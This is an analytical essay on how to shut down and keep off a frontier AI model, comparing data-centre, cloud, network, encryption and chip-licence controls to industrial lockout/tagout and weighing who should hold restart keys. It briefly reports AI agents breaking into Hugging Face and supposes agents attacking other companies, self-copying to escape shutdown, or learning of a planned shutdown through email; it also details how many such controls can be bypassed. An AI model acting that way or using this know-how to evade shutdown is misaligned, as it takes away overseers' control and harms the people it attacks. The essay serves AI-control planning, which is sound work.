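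On the Brown ladder, people move to the next rung when the last one fails, which is a sensible way to stop a system. Under lockout, though, a fitter who has switched off the motor still closes the valve and bleeds the accumulator. Someone who wants a model to stay off should likewise make several cuts, including at least one that nobody can reverse from a keyboard.

### Seven isolation points

The table compares seven places to cut. The times are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared, and the last column applies OSHA's distinction between push buttons and isolating devices.

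| Isolation point | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | How someone reverses it | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer, or a cloud provider that resells the model | Minutes to hours | Nothing beyond customers' use of the model | A change of settings | Push button |
| Running model | Developer | Minutes | Usually nothing | One command, or automatic recovery | Push button |
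| Cloud account | Provider, or the developer for its own credentials | Minutes to hours | Everything else in the account | A command by the provider | Push button in another company's hands |
| Network | Provider, internet carriers | Minutes at one site | Other traffic on the same links, including remote monitoring | Replacing the cable or changing a setting | Isolating device for data, if someone unplugs the cable |
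| Server or rack | Provider's staff on site | Hours for thousands of chips | Other work on the same servers | Closing the breakers by hand | Isolating device |
| Whole facility | Data-centre operator | Seconds if abrupt, hours if orderly | Every customer's work in the building | A restart in stages | Isolating device, if it covers every power source |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Minutes physically, much longer if lawyers are involved | Often no computing at all while backup power lasts | Reconnection by the utility | Isolating device for the grid supply only |

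### Access, the running model and the account

A developer can close a model to its users quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*, so it closed both models to everyone. Dawn's *Anthropic disables flagship AI models after US govt orders* reports that by late that evening AWS had said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

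Restoring access was almost as simple. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to reopen Fable 5 on its own services the next day and on three cloud platforms as soon as it could. Closing access leaves the weights in storage and the chips ready to use, and it does not by itself stop a developer's own staff or internal programs from using the model. It is a good first step when the danger comes from how customers use the model, but a poor one against what the model does unprompted.

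Stopping the running model deals with that second danger. The command takes seconds, but deciding to give it may take much longer. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had automated monitoring alert staff to dangerous behaviour. It told staff to pause the activity unless they could identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This default is useful because the activity stops if staff can't decide. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a narrower tool, also described by Axios, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account and then block the credentials the agent would need. All of these are push buttons, and an orchestrator that restores the declared number of replicas can undo a stop applied in the wrong place.

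Suspending the cloud account puts the provider in control of it, so the developer's staff can no longer restart the model there on their own. This helps if some of them want to restart it. The drawback is that the account may also hold customer records, billing systems or logs that investigators need. A suspension may also block new servers without stopping programs that are already running, so the developer should find out in advance what its provider's suspension would do. The provider must also know that an account is involved in the case before it can suspend it, a weakness that Brown identifies on its second rung.

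### The network

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." He called a global one almost impossible. The difference is the number of paths. One rack may have a handful of cables, while a large data centre has links to several carriers, and a separate management network may offer another way in.

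A network cut stops new requests from reaching the model, stops an agent from acting on other people's computers and prevents anyone from copying the weights out over that link. The chips can still compute, so a training run whose data and chips are all in one building could carry on for weeks with no outside connection. To halt it through the network, staff would have to cut the links between the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on such links among the controls to place in data centres.

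The method of cutting a network connection matters as much as the location. Anyone with the right password can reverse a firewall rule that blocks traffic. Unplugging a cable is closer to the physical isolation used in lockout/tagout, because someone has to go to the equipment to reconnect it and an inspector can see that it is unplugged. Either method can also block the developer's own stop commands and remote sensors, so staff need a way to work on site before they cut the last link.

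### The server and the rack

Turning off the racks that hold the model is the first cut in the sequence that really resembles lockout. If each rack in the example holds 80 chips and each provider keeps its chips in one building, the 24,000 chips fill 300 racks, 150 of them at provider A. Servers usually draw power from two separate circuits to keep running if one fails, so opening a single breaker would not turn them off. Provider A therefore has about 300 breakers to open. If it takes two minutes to open, lock and label each breaker, one person would need ten hours and five people would need two hours.

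Locking a breaker that feeds a whole row of racks takes fewer locks than locking each rack separately, but it also cuts power to any other machines on the row. Some racks have power strips that staff can switch off over the network, which is even quicker. These strips do cut the electricity, but a remote command can restore it, so they belong in the same category as push buttons unless someone also opens the breaker that feeds them.

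Racks can also store electrical energy. Some data centres place battery units in them, each supplying 3 to 4 kilowatts, according to *Incident Review* (2025) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's power grid. If a battery sits between the breaker and the server, the server switches to battery power when the breaker opens, so staff have to disconnect the battery too.

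### How a data centre keeps its power on

Most data centres take electricity from a utility, and almost all the equipment between the utility's line and the servers is there to keep the servers running through interruptions. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, takes over the moment the grid voltage drops. NERC describes central units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) from a bank of batteries, which need to last only until a backup generator starts. Other sites use a spinning flywheel, whose momentum drives a generator for the short time a diesel engine needs to start and take over.

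If each chip draws 2 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, provider A's chips draw 24 MW, provider B's 16 MW and provider C's 8 MW. Provider A would have between five and twelve of the central battery units backing up its racks.

A growing number of sites also have their own power plants. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites a count of 59 data centres, with about 90 gigawatts of planned capacity in total, that are meant to generate power on site with gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. In a separate count, 12 projects would rely mainly on their own supply. A utility can switch off little or nothing at such sites. An off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its turbines failed for 24 hours.

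### When data centres left the grid in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, and three accidents there have shown what happens when they lose grid power. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt power line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and NERC counted six drops in voltage within 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched themselves to backup power, although the utility had not disconnected any of them.

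Many of these data centres had controls that count disturbances. A typical setting moves the building to backup power after three drops within a minute and keeps it there until a person switches it back. At the third drop, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), puts the number of separate connections at about 60, each drawing between 2 and 85 MW. Each of the three installations in the example would fall within that range.

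In February 2025, a fault on another high-voltage line led about 40 data centres to switch to backup power at the same time. They had been using more electricity than a million homes (Blunt and Hiller, 2026, *A New Threat to Power Grids*).

The largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reported to a committee of PJM, the regional grid operator, that about 3,800 MW had moved to backup power after a line failed. This was nearly 4 per cent of the electricity PJM was supplying at the time. When the first data centres switched to backup power, the voltage on the grid rose, which caused others to switch too. Their owners moved them back to the grid within 30 minutes. Power Magazine called each such transfer a clean success inside the building, where the equipment had done what its owners set it to do.

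None of these faults was an attempt to stop the computers, and the grid was available again soon after each one. They show that a data centre's servers can keep running when it loses its utility supply, but not how long they could run if the utility refused to reconnect it, which depends on fuel. *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, a newsletter piece by Gottlieb, gives the best indication of a longer run. It cites Virginia's environmental regulator as reporting that data centres used backup power for several days after a substation fire in 2025. They may be able to run for longer if trucks can deliver more fuel.

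One data centre fed current back into the July 2026 fault three times, according to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. The line could therefore have been live even after a utility worker opened a switch at the far end. A building with its own generation needs isolation on both sides of the connection.

The most useful place to cut power is downstream of the point where all the sources meet. A single open breaker between the UPS and the racks blocks power from the grid, the central batteries, the generators and any on-site plant. Further upstream, staff have to open the utility feed, stop the generators from starting automatically and disconnect the batteries. If they miss one, the servers stay on. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off control that disconnects the servers and the UPS at once, but someone still has to lock the breakers open afterwards to keep the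 power off.

### What US authorities can do about the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway system at short notice. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site on such grounds, and its drafters did not imagine a building whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. If the private firms involved refuse to act, the realistic route is a court order, which would take time. Even with an order, Colgan and colleagues consider a grid cut a weak backstop because of backup power and the difficulty of finding the right building.

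Finding the building may become harder. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Wharton describes draft NERC rules under which owners and operators of computing sites would register with NERC, but only for sites of at least 50 MW with a high-voltage connection. Officials could use the register to find out whom to call about a large site, but Provider A's 24 MW could be in a building too small to be listed.

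Colgan and colleagues analyze the legal gap that appears when a moderately dangerous system runs on known machines and the people in charge of them can't or won't act. In a national catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles, and if the operator cooperates, they don't need a power to compel anyone. The analysis also excludes systems that can copy themselves elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order, since cutting the power to one building would be unlikely to stop them.

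The federal government has some influence over whether data centres use the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on backup generators, so that their computers could keep working while more grid power went to air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The June order to Anthropic affected an AI model faster than anything in electricity law would have, but it relied on export controls and the developer's compliance.

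### Shutting down in order and warning people

A published procedure from an astronomical observatory shows what an orderly shutdown looks like in practice. LSST's *Computer Room Shutdown and Recovery* covers a computer room at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. If the room is in a critical state and staff expect no fix within a couple of hours, they power off everything. If a fix is close, they turn off only machines on a list of safe ones. The full shutdown has four tiers:

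1. Computing staff turn off low-risk machines, such as one used only to view images, without asking or telling their owners.
2. They turn off further machines after alerting the owners, while the observatory's control system keeps running.
3. They take down the control system, most network equipment and the remote management links of all racks but one. Communications with the summit stay up, and so does the machine that monitors cooling.
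4. They turn off everything that remains, including the communications.

Two features of this list would transfer well to AI compute. The observatory decided in advance who may turn off what, so staff don't have to find a machine's owner before turning it off. It also keeps monitoring and communications running until the end, so staff can see whether the earlier steps worked. Some machines on the list can go off at any time, but one can go off only when the telescope it serves is not taking data.

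Before LSST staff turn off two of the telescope's servers, they move the virtual machines on them to a third server. This preserves useful work at a telescope, but it would be dangerous in an AI isolation because it would move the model to hardware that nobody plans to turn off. The provider should move only other customers' work, after checking that none of it belongs to the stopped model.

A commercial model's users are the counterpart to a factory's affected employees. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they received no warning. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration among customers in cybersecurity and technology. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* identifies continuity as the main problem for a law firm and advises against letting critical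 work depend on one model. McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) similarly advises organisations to plan for a shutdown before it happens.

Users need the most care when stopping the model could cause physical harm. A hospital may use the model to decide which scans a doctor reads first, and a utility may use it to schedule urgent repairs. These users need to know when the model will stop, how long it will stay off and whom to call, and they need time to switch to another model or to manual work. A developer can't compile a list of such users during an emergency, so it should ask customers beforehand whether they depend on the model for safety.

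Other customers in the same building are easier to overlook. If provider A's building draws 100 MW, shutting down the whole building to stop the model's 24 MW also stops 76 MW of unrelated computing, some of which could belong to a hospital. This is the main argument for cutting at the racks, and it remains strong even in an emergency.

When the model's own behaviour is the reason for the shutdown, advance notice could reach agents that read a company's email or internal messages, or an employee who wants to save a copy of the weights. The people planning the shutdown should then use a channel that the model cannot reach and tell most customers only once the first cuts are in place.

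Cutting power abruptly erases data in memory, including evidence of what the model was doing, and may damage files that programs were writing. Rapid swings in the power that AI data centres draw already cause batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out, according to *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026). These problems come from repeated swings in normal use, so they don't show how much harm a single cut would do, but they are a reason to reduce the load in steps when there is time.

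The grid is a lesser worry at this scale. All 24,000 chips in the example draw 48 MW, little more than 1 per cent of the demand that dropped off the grid in July 2026 without causing a wider failure. A government that ordered dozens of large data centres off at once would have to take the risk to the grid more seriously and warn the grid operator first. NERC advises reconnecting large users gradually, because a sudden return can also upset the balance between supply and demand.

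### Choosing for the example

Suppose first that the developer plans a 30-day pause to investigate worrying test results. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the shutdown can follow the order of the inventory.

1. A week ahead, the developer warns its customers, starting with those that depend on the model for safety. The providers move other customers' work off the 300 racks.
2. The developer closes user access and lets the remaining requests finish.
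3. It turns off the automation at all three providers, sets the number of replicas to zero and saves the logs.
4. The providers block the developer's accounts from renting new chips. Whoever runs each of the nine stores of weights blocks access to the copy there and, where possible, disconnects the storage physically.
5. Staff at each provider open the breakers for the racks, disconnect any batteries inside them and apply locks and tags.

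The racks are the right place for the main cut here. Cutting power there blocks supply from the grid, the central batteries and the generators, and once the other customers have moved, it affects only this model. The network can stay up until the last step so that staff can watch the shutdown. Turning off whole buildings or their grid connections would be much more disruptive without isolating the model any further.

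It is also expensive. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 24,000 idle chips cost about $35 million over 30 days. The developer may prefer to isolate only its accounts and the nine copies of the weights, and let the providers rent the chips to others. That is reasonable for a pause that rests on trust, but it gives up the power cut, the only one an inspector could confirm by looking at an open breaker. In the interview with Hall, Vermeer doubted that companies have the incentive to use even a simple kill switch, because stopping disrupts their operations and weakens their competitive position.

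Suppose instead that agents running on the model are breaking into other companies' computers. Speed matters more than order, and several cuts have to happen together. All three providers freeze the accounts and disconnect the model's servers from the outside network, while the developer sends the stop command to all 1,500 replicas through the providers' management links. Freezing the accounts prevents failover software from renting replacements, and the network cut protects the agents' victims even if the stop command fails. If the providers acted one after another, recovery software would have time to move the work to a provider that hadn't acted yet. The developer warns safety-critical customers as the cuts are made, not beforehand.

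Everything done so far can be reversed from a keyboard, so provider staff then go to the racks. This would take five people at provider A about two hours. If the servers are still computing and investigators want the data in memory, the providers can unplug the network cables and leave the power on for a short, fixed time. If staff lose control of the servers or cannot be sure that the network is closed, they should use the room's emergency power-off control, even though this will harm other customers with servers there.

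The plan fails if one provider refuses. Without provider C's cooperation, 250 replicas keep running on 4,000 chips, and if the utility disconnected the building, its generators would probably start. The remaining options are to get a court order or to persuade every carrier that serves the building to cut its links. The developer could avoid much of this by signing a rental contract, before it loads the model, that gives it the right to have its racks turned off within a set time.

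## Locks, tags and who holds the key

After provider A's staff open and padlock about 300 breakers, someone has to hold the keys. In a factory, each key stays with the worker who would get hurt if the machine started. Most of the people a restarted AI model could hurt are outside the data centre, and the company that wants it running again usually has the controls.

### One worker, one lock, one key

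A fitter working alone hangs a personal lock on each isolation point and keeps the keys. OSHA calls this exclusive control, meaning the fitter has the authority to stop anyone else from re-energising the press and is always in a position to do so. Employers may not use the same locks for other purposes, such as closing a toolbox, so a worker who finds one knows what it is for.

OSHA's proposed rule would have let one lock protect a whole crew, with a single employee attaching and removing it. The final rule requires every crew member to attach a personal lock or tag. OSHA reasoned that workers should not have to rely completely on other people for their protection, and that a personal lock reinforces each worker's right to check that the machine is de-energized. Supervisors who see the lock also know that someone is still working on the machine.

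If five people isolating provider A's racks each had to lock all 300 breakers, they would need 1,500 padlocks. With a group lockbox they need 305. They put one lock on each breaker and place the 300 keys in a box, which each of the five then locks with a personal padlock. Nobody can reach the keys until all five have removed their padlocks. Where several crews work on one machine, each crew leader locks the master box and puts the key to that lock in a smaller box, which the crew members then lock with their own padlocks.

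A spoken headcount cannot replace each worker's own lock or tag. In 2005 the commission that reviews OSHA citations upheld one against the power company Exelon, ruling that each worker needs a personal device even when the employer uses tags. An email from a key holder agreeing to a restart would have the same weakness as the headcount, because a forged email would also get the lock removed.

Many jobs run longer than one shift, so the incoming worker usually hangs a lock before the outgoing worker removes one. If the shifts do not overlap, the crew can use a job lock, which goes on first and comes off last. The person in charge of each shift has a key to it. OSHA allows the job lock to be labeled with the name of a department instead of a person. An AI developer's 30-day pause would need a similar arrangement, since it will run through weekends and holidays and a keyholder might resign during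 it. The key should belong to an office with named deputies, and each new holder should check the isolation before accepting the key.

### When the people at risk are outside

The fitter knows when the work is finished and would be hurt by a wrong restart. With AI, the people with the knowledge are usually not the people at risk. If agents running on the model break into a hospital's systems, patients may be harmed, but they can't hang a lock and may not know that anyone plans a restart. The developer knows the most about the model, but it loses money every day the chips sit idle.

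Someone therefore has to hold a key on behalf of the people at risk. This job is harder than the fitter's, because a representative can be careless or come under pressure from the developer. Keeping a press off for another hour endangers nobody, but a representative who refuses to unlock the compute can do harm if a hospital relies on the model and needs it back.

| Key holder | Main strength | Why it might approve a dangerous restart | Why it might block a safe one |
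|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (here, the developer) | Knows the model best | Loses revenue and customers while the model is off | Fear of blame for a second incident |
| Cloud provider | Controls the breakers and accounts, with staff on site | The developer is its customer | Knows little about the model and fears liability |
| Regulator | Acts for the public and may have legal powers | Political pressure, or reliance on the developer's data | Slow procedures and few specialists |
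| Independent auditor | Technical skill without revenue from the model | The developer may choose the auditor and pay its fees | Too little access to reach a judgement |

A cloud provider isn't always fully independent of the developer. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic, whose models they host. The regulator and the auditor are more independent, but neither has staff in the data centre. They can still hold keys, because a key holder doesn't need to be able to switch anything on or off. The provider can look after the lockbox as long as someone else's padlock is also on it.

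The operator should usually hold a key too, because its engineers may learn of a danger before anyone else. Adding the operator's padlock can't make a wrong restart easier, since the lockbox opens only when every keyholder agrees.

### Padlocked breakers and removed cables

Padlocks for breakers exist now and cost little. Provider A's staff could lock the breakers, put the keys in a box and let the auditor and the regulator add their own padlocks to the box. A provider that wanted to cheat could use bolt cutters, but numbered seals on the breakers and the box would make that hard to hide. Because the padlocks secure only the breakers, the provider could also feed the racks from another circuit or move the servers to a different rack. The auditor needs a list of the servers' serial numbers to detect such a move.

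OSHA exempts plug-in equipment from its lockout rule if unplugging it controls the hazard and the worker servicing it has exclusive control of the plug. Nobody has that control over an unplugged network cable in a data centre, because anyone in the aisle can push it back in or fetch a spare. To keep the connection off, staff have to take the cable away and either lock the rack's door or fill the empty socket with a locking plug. The provider could override this by force, as it could the padlock, with some risk of leaving traces.

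### Cloud locks that are really tags

Cloud providers already offer many controls that block commands. The same control can be a lock for one user and only a warning for an administrator who can remove it without anyone else's consent.

On AWS, a customer with many accounts can group them into an organisation and attach a deny policy, which forbids certain actions, such as renting servers with AI chips. The policy overrides any permission that an account's own administrators grant, so an engineer in one of those accounts can't get round it. But it doesn't apply to users in the management account at the top of the organisation, and administrators there can detach it with one command.

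It also blocks only new requests, so servers that are already running stay on. AWS exempts the special roles its own services use to act for a customer, including the one Auto Scaling groups use to launch servers. A policy against renting servers could therefore stop an engineer from launching one while an Auto Scaling group kept replacing servers automatically, unless someone had suspended the group's Launch process.

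Account suspension works as a lock against the developer, because only the provider's staff can lift it. An outsider who doubts the provider should treat the suspension as a tag.

| Control available now | Who can lift it alone | For the developer | For the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not restart" note on the account | Anyone with access to the account | Tag | Tag |
| Number of replicas set to zero | The developer's engineers, or automation | Tag | Tag |
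| Deny policy set by the developer | The developer's top-level administrators | Tag | Tag |
| Encryption key disabled in the provider's key service | The developer's key administrators | Tag | Tag |
| Account suspended by the provider | The provider's authorised staff | Lock | Tag |

The developer can strengthen a deny policy by changing who can reach the management account. If logging in requires a physical security token and the auditor locks the only token in a safe, the developer's administrators need the auditor's consent to reach the account, provided that no other login or stored access key still works. The developer could still get around this through the provider, which can restore access for customers who have lost their tokens.

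Providers could build a better lock if customers asked for one. AWS's storage service has a retention setting that stops even the account's most powerful user from deleting a file before a fixed date, short of closing the whole account. The setting doesn't stop anyone from running a model, but it shows that customers can choose a control they can't later undo. A provider could offer a similar lock on restarts that needs an outside body's approval to lift. For the provider, this would still be only a tag, because its engineers write and maintain the software and could bypass the lock.

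### Splitting the key to the weights

Encryption locks the stored copies of the weights. The developer encrypts all nine copies with a random key and erases every unencrypted version, so the files are useless without the key. However large the weights are, the key is only 32 bytes long and can be printed on a card. Destroying it would come close to draining the accumulator, because it would disable all the encrypted copies at once.

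A developer that keeps the key has only hung a tag. The key therefore has to be split, and a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this in such a way that any three of five holders can rebuild it while two learn nothing. It relies on the fact that three points fix a parabola. Suppose the secret is 7. The developer picks two other numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms

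*f(x)* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

The five holders receive *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 21, *f*(3) = 34, *f*(4) = 51 and *f*(5) = 72. The first three can recover the secret by computing 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7, and any other three can do so with different multipliers. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two of the points, so two holders can't tell which one is right. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

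The mathematics is reliable, and organisations that guard valuable keys already use arrangements like this. For example, the master key of the internet's address system is used to sign other keys only at ceremonies where at least three of a site's seven outside officers help to unlock it. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed one of these ceremonies by several days. Giving outsiders shares of the key to a frontier model's weights is still a proposal.

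Splitting the key doesn't help if someone kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, or a copy of the key from before the split. Three holders could also collude, or a court could order them to hand over their shares. The holders have to combine their shares to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer they use could keep the rebuilt key. After that restart, the developer would need to encrypt the weights again with a new key. Encryption in storage has no effect while the model is running, because the chips then have the weights in usable form, so the model must be shut down before the split key can help keep it off.

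### Chips that need a licence

The locks described so far control access to a building, an account or a file. Researchers have also proposed building a lock into the AI chip itself, which they call a hardware-enabled mechanism. In one design, the chip needs a valid licence to run normally. The licence is a short message that names the chip, states how long it may run or how much computing it may do, and carries the issuer's digital signature. The chip checks the signature against a number that its manufacturer built in. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until someone loads a new one.

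Unlike a remote command, expiry stops the chip without anyone having to reach it, so an operator can't keep it running by blocking messages. Expiry would also apply wherever the operator moved the chip.

Refusing to renew licences would be a slow way to stop the chips. If the 24,000 chips have 30-day licences with expiry dates spread evenly through the month, about 800 would stop each day, and the last ones would run for another 30 days. With daily licences, all the chips would stop within a day, but the issuer would have to deliver 24,000 renewals every day, and an outage at its office could shut down every chip that depends on it.

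Scher and Thiergart describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which go further. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip and can enforce different rules, such as saving snapshots of the chip's memory or limiting which other chips it may connect to. A protective enclosure can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. An owner who cheats could therefore lose the chip, but so could an honest owner if there is a false alarm. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, false alarms would destroy 24 chips a year in the example.

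Intel has sold server processors with features that a paid licence unlocks, but AI chips that need a renewed licence to run remain a proposal. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of the flexible guarantees in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first. They set a high standard because they wanted the mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced state. A company that faces inspections and prosecution at home would have fewer ways to attack its own chips than such a state would.

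The licence issuer could override such a lock, and so could a thief who copied the issuer's signing key. The manufacturer might be able to override it with a firmware update. An owner with enough skill and money might break the enclosure or reset the chip's count of how long it has run.

### The dispute over built-in locks

In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips, the company published a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues against any built-in control that could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent.

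Nvidia's main argument is that a switch that lets a government disable chips would also be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", who would need to break only one mechanism to stop machines everywhere. It lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses its processors. Nvidia says good security practice layers several safeguards so that no single weakness can bring a system down, and that the law wisely requires companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them.

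The post also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA promoted in 1993. Custodians would have held the keys to users' messages in escrow, in case government officials needed them. Security researchers found flaws that allowed tampering, and users trusted the chip less because the government had a way in. Reber rejects comparisons with software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it. A closer comparison, he writes, is a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

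Supporters of licensed chips can answer some of these objections. The manufacturer could publish the licence scheme's design and tell every buyer how it works. The scheme could cover only data-centre AI chips and leave out the processors in scanners and radar. The issuer could split its signing key among several holders, so that a thief who stole one share could not forge a licence. The issuer also doesn't need to see what a chip is computing, whereas the Clipper Chip would have let officials read private messages.

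Those answers address the objection to secret backdoors better than the objection to a single point of failure. Splitting the signing key makes forgery harder, but it also adds ways for the issuer to fail to deliver a renewal. A fault in the design would affect every chip of that type, while a mistake with a padlock stops one rack. For a pause at three known providers, padlocks and split keys provide most of the control needed, with much less risk to everyone else. The case for licensed chips is stronger when nobody knows where the chips are or when the owner will not let anyone in.

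The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, puts more weight on Nvidia's motives. It accuses the company of saying anything to keep selling chips, and cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that there was "no evidence" of diversion to China. Huang has since changed position. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This change weakens Nvidia's credibility on smuggling but has no bearing on whether a kill switch would be safe.

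Nvidia has also accepted more monitoring. In *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company decided to make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips. The tool, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and government audits use its records. By contrast, the software that Reber defended in 2025 was optional and user-controlled. But a record of a chip's location is closer to a tag than to a lock, so Nvidia can require it and still oppose kill switches.

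### What Congress may require

US legislation on chip security is also mostly about tags. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

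On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text, and the Act was not yet law.

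The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) lists several methods the government could choose from: periodic on-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips, and location pings. In a ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Another machine could answer in the chip's place if someone extracted the private key that identifies it, as Scher and Thiergart warn.

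The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

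*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal experience, raises two sensible objections to the committee's version of the bill. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be a surprise, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrive. It also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement, though this may matter less if officials act early.

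The Act would change little for the model on 24,000 chips. The committee's version covers chips that someone exports, or moves to or within a foreign country, so it would not cover racks in Virginia. None of its listed methods would stop a chip from running. The Act might eventually lead to locks through a study. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version, says that within a year of enactment the Commerce Department would assess further measures, including tamper prevention and ways to verify what a chip is computing. The department could then require them within two years. If the final law keeps that schedule and passes this month, such requirements could come by about the end of 2029.

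### How many holders should have to agree

A group lockbox opens only when every worker has removed their lock, so one missing worker can delay the restart. If a worker has left the site, OSHA lets the employer remove the lock after confirming the absence and making all reasonable efforts to reach the worker. The employer must also make sure the worker knows about the removal before they start work there again. Copying this exception for AI would let the operator remove any key holder's lock. The alternative is to require approval from only some of the key holders.

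Suppose there are five holders. A developer asks for a restart that would be dangerous, and each holder wrongly approves it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If three approvals are enough, the chance of a wrong restart is the chance that three, four or five holders make the mistake:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9 per cent.

Now suppose that the restart is safe and every available holder would approve it, but each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1. The chance of deadlock, with at least three holders missing, is also 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five to approve reduces the chance of a wrong restart to 0.001 per cent (0.1⁵), because all five would have to be mistaken, but it raises the chance of deadlock to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵), because a single absence would block the restart.

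| Approvals needed | Wrong restart | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single holder with the same failings would have a 10 per cent chance of each error, so the three-of-five rule is better on both counts. If a wrong restart is much worse than a delay, four of five may be better. Giving each holder a deputy who decides only when the holder is away, and who is also unavailable one time in ten, reduces the chance of deadlock under the four-of-five rule from 8.1 to 0.1 per cent.

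The independence assumption is more doubtful, because all five holders may rely on the same test results from the developer. Suppose each still errs 10 per cent of the time, but half of those errors come from a report that misleads all five holders at once. The chance of a wrong restart is then about 5 per cent whether the rule requires three approvals or five. In that case, a second source of evidence would reduce the risk more than another key holder would. The developer could also keep asking for a restart. Ten independent attempts under the three-of-five rule would raise the chance of at least one wrong approval from 0.9 to 8 per cent, so a refusal should stand until something relevant has changed.

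The holders will not be equally reliable either. Suppose the five are the three cloud providers, a regulator and an auditor, and that commercial pressure raises each provider's chance of wrongly approving to 0.5. The three-of-five rule then gives a 20 per cent chance of a wrong restart, mainly because the three providers can approve one by themselves. Requiring the regulator, the auditor and at least one provider brings that back to 0.9 per cent. It also raises the chance of deadlock to 19 per cent, though deputies for the regulator and the auditor would cut this to about 2 per cent.

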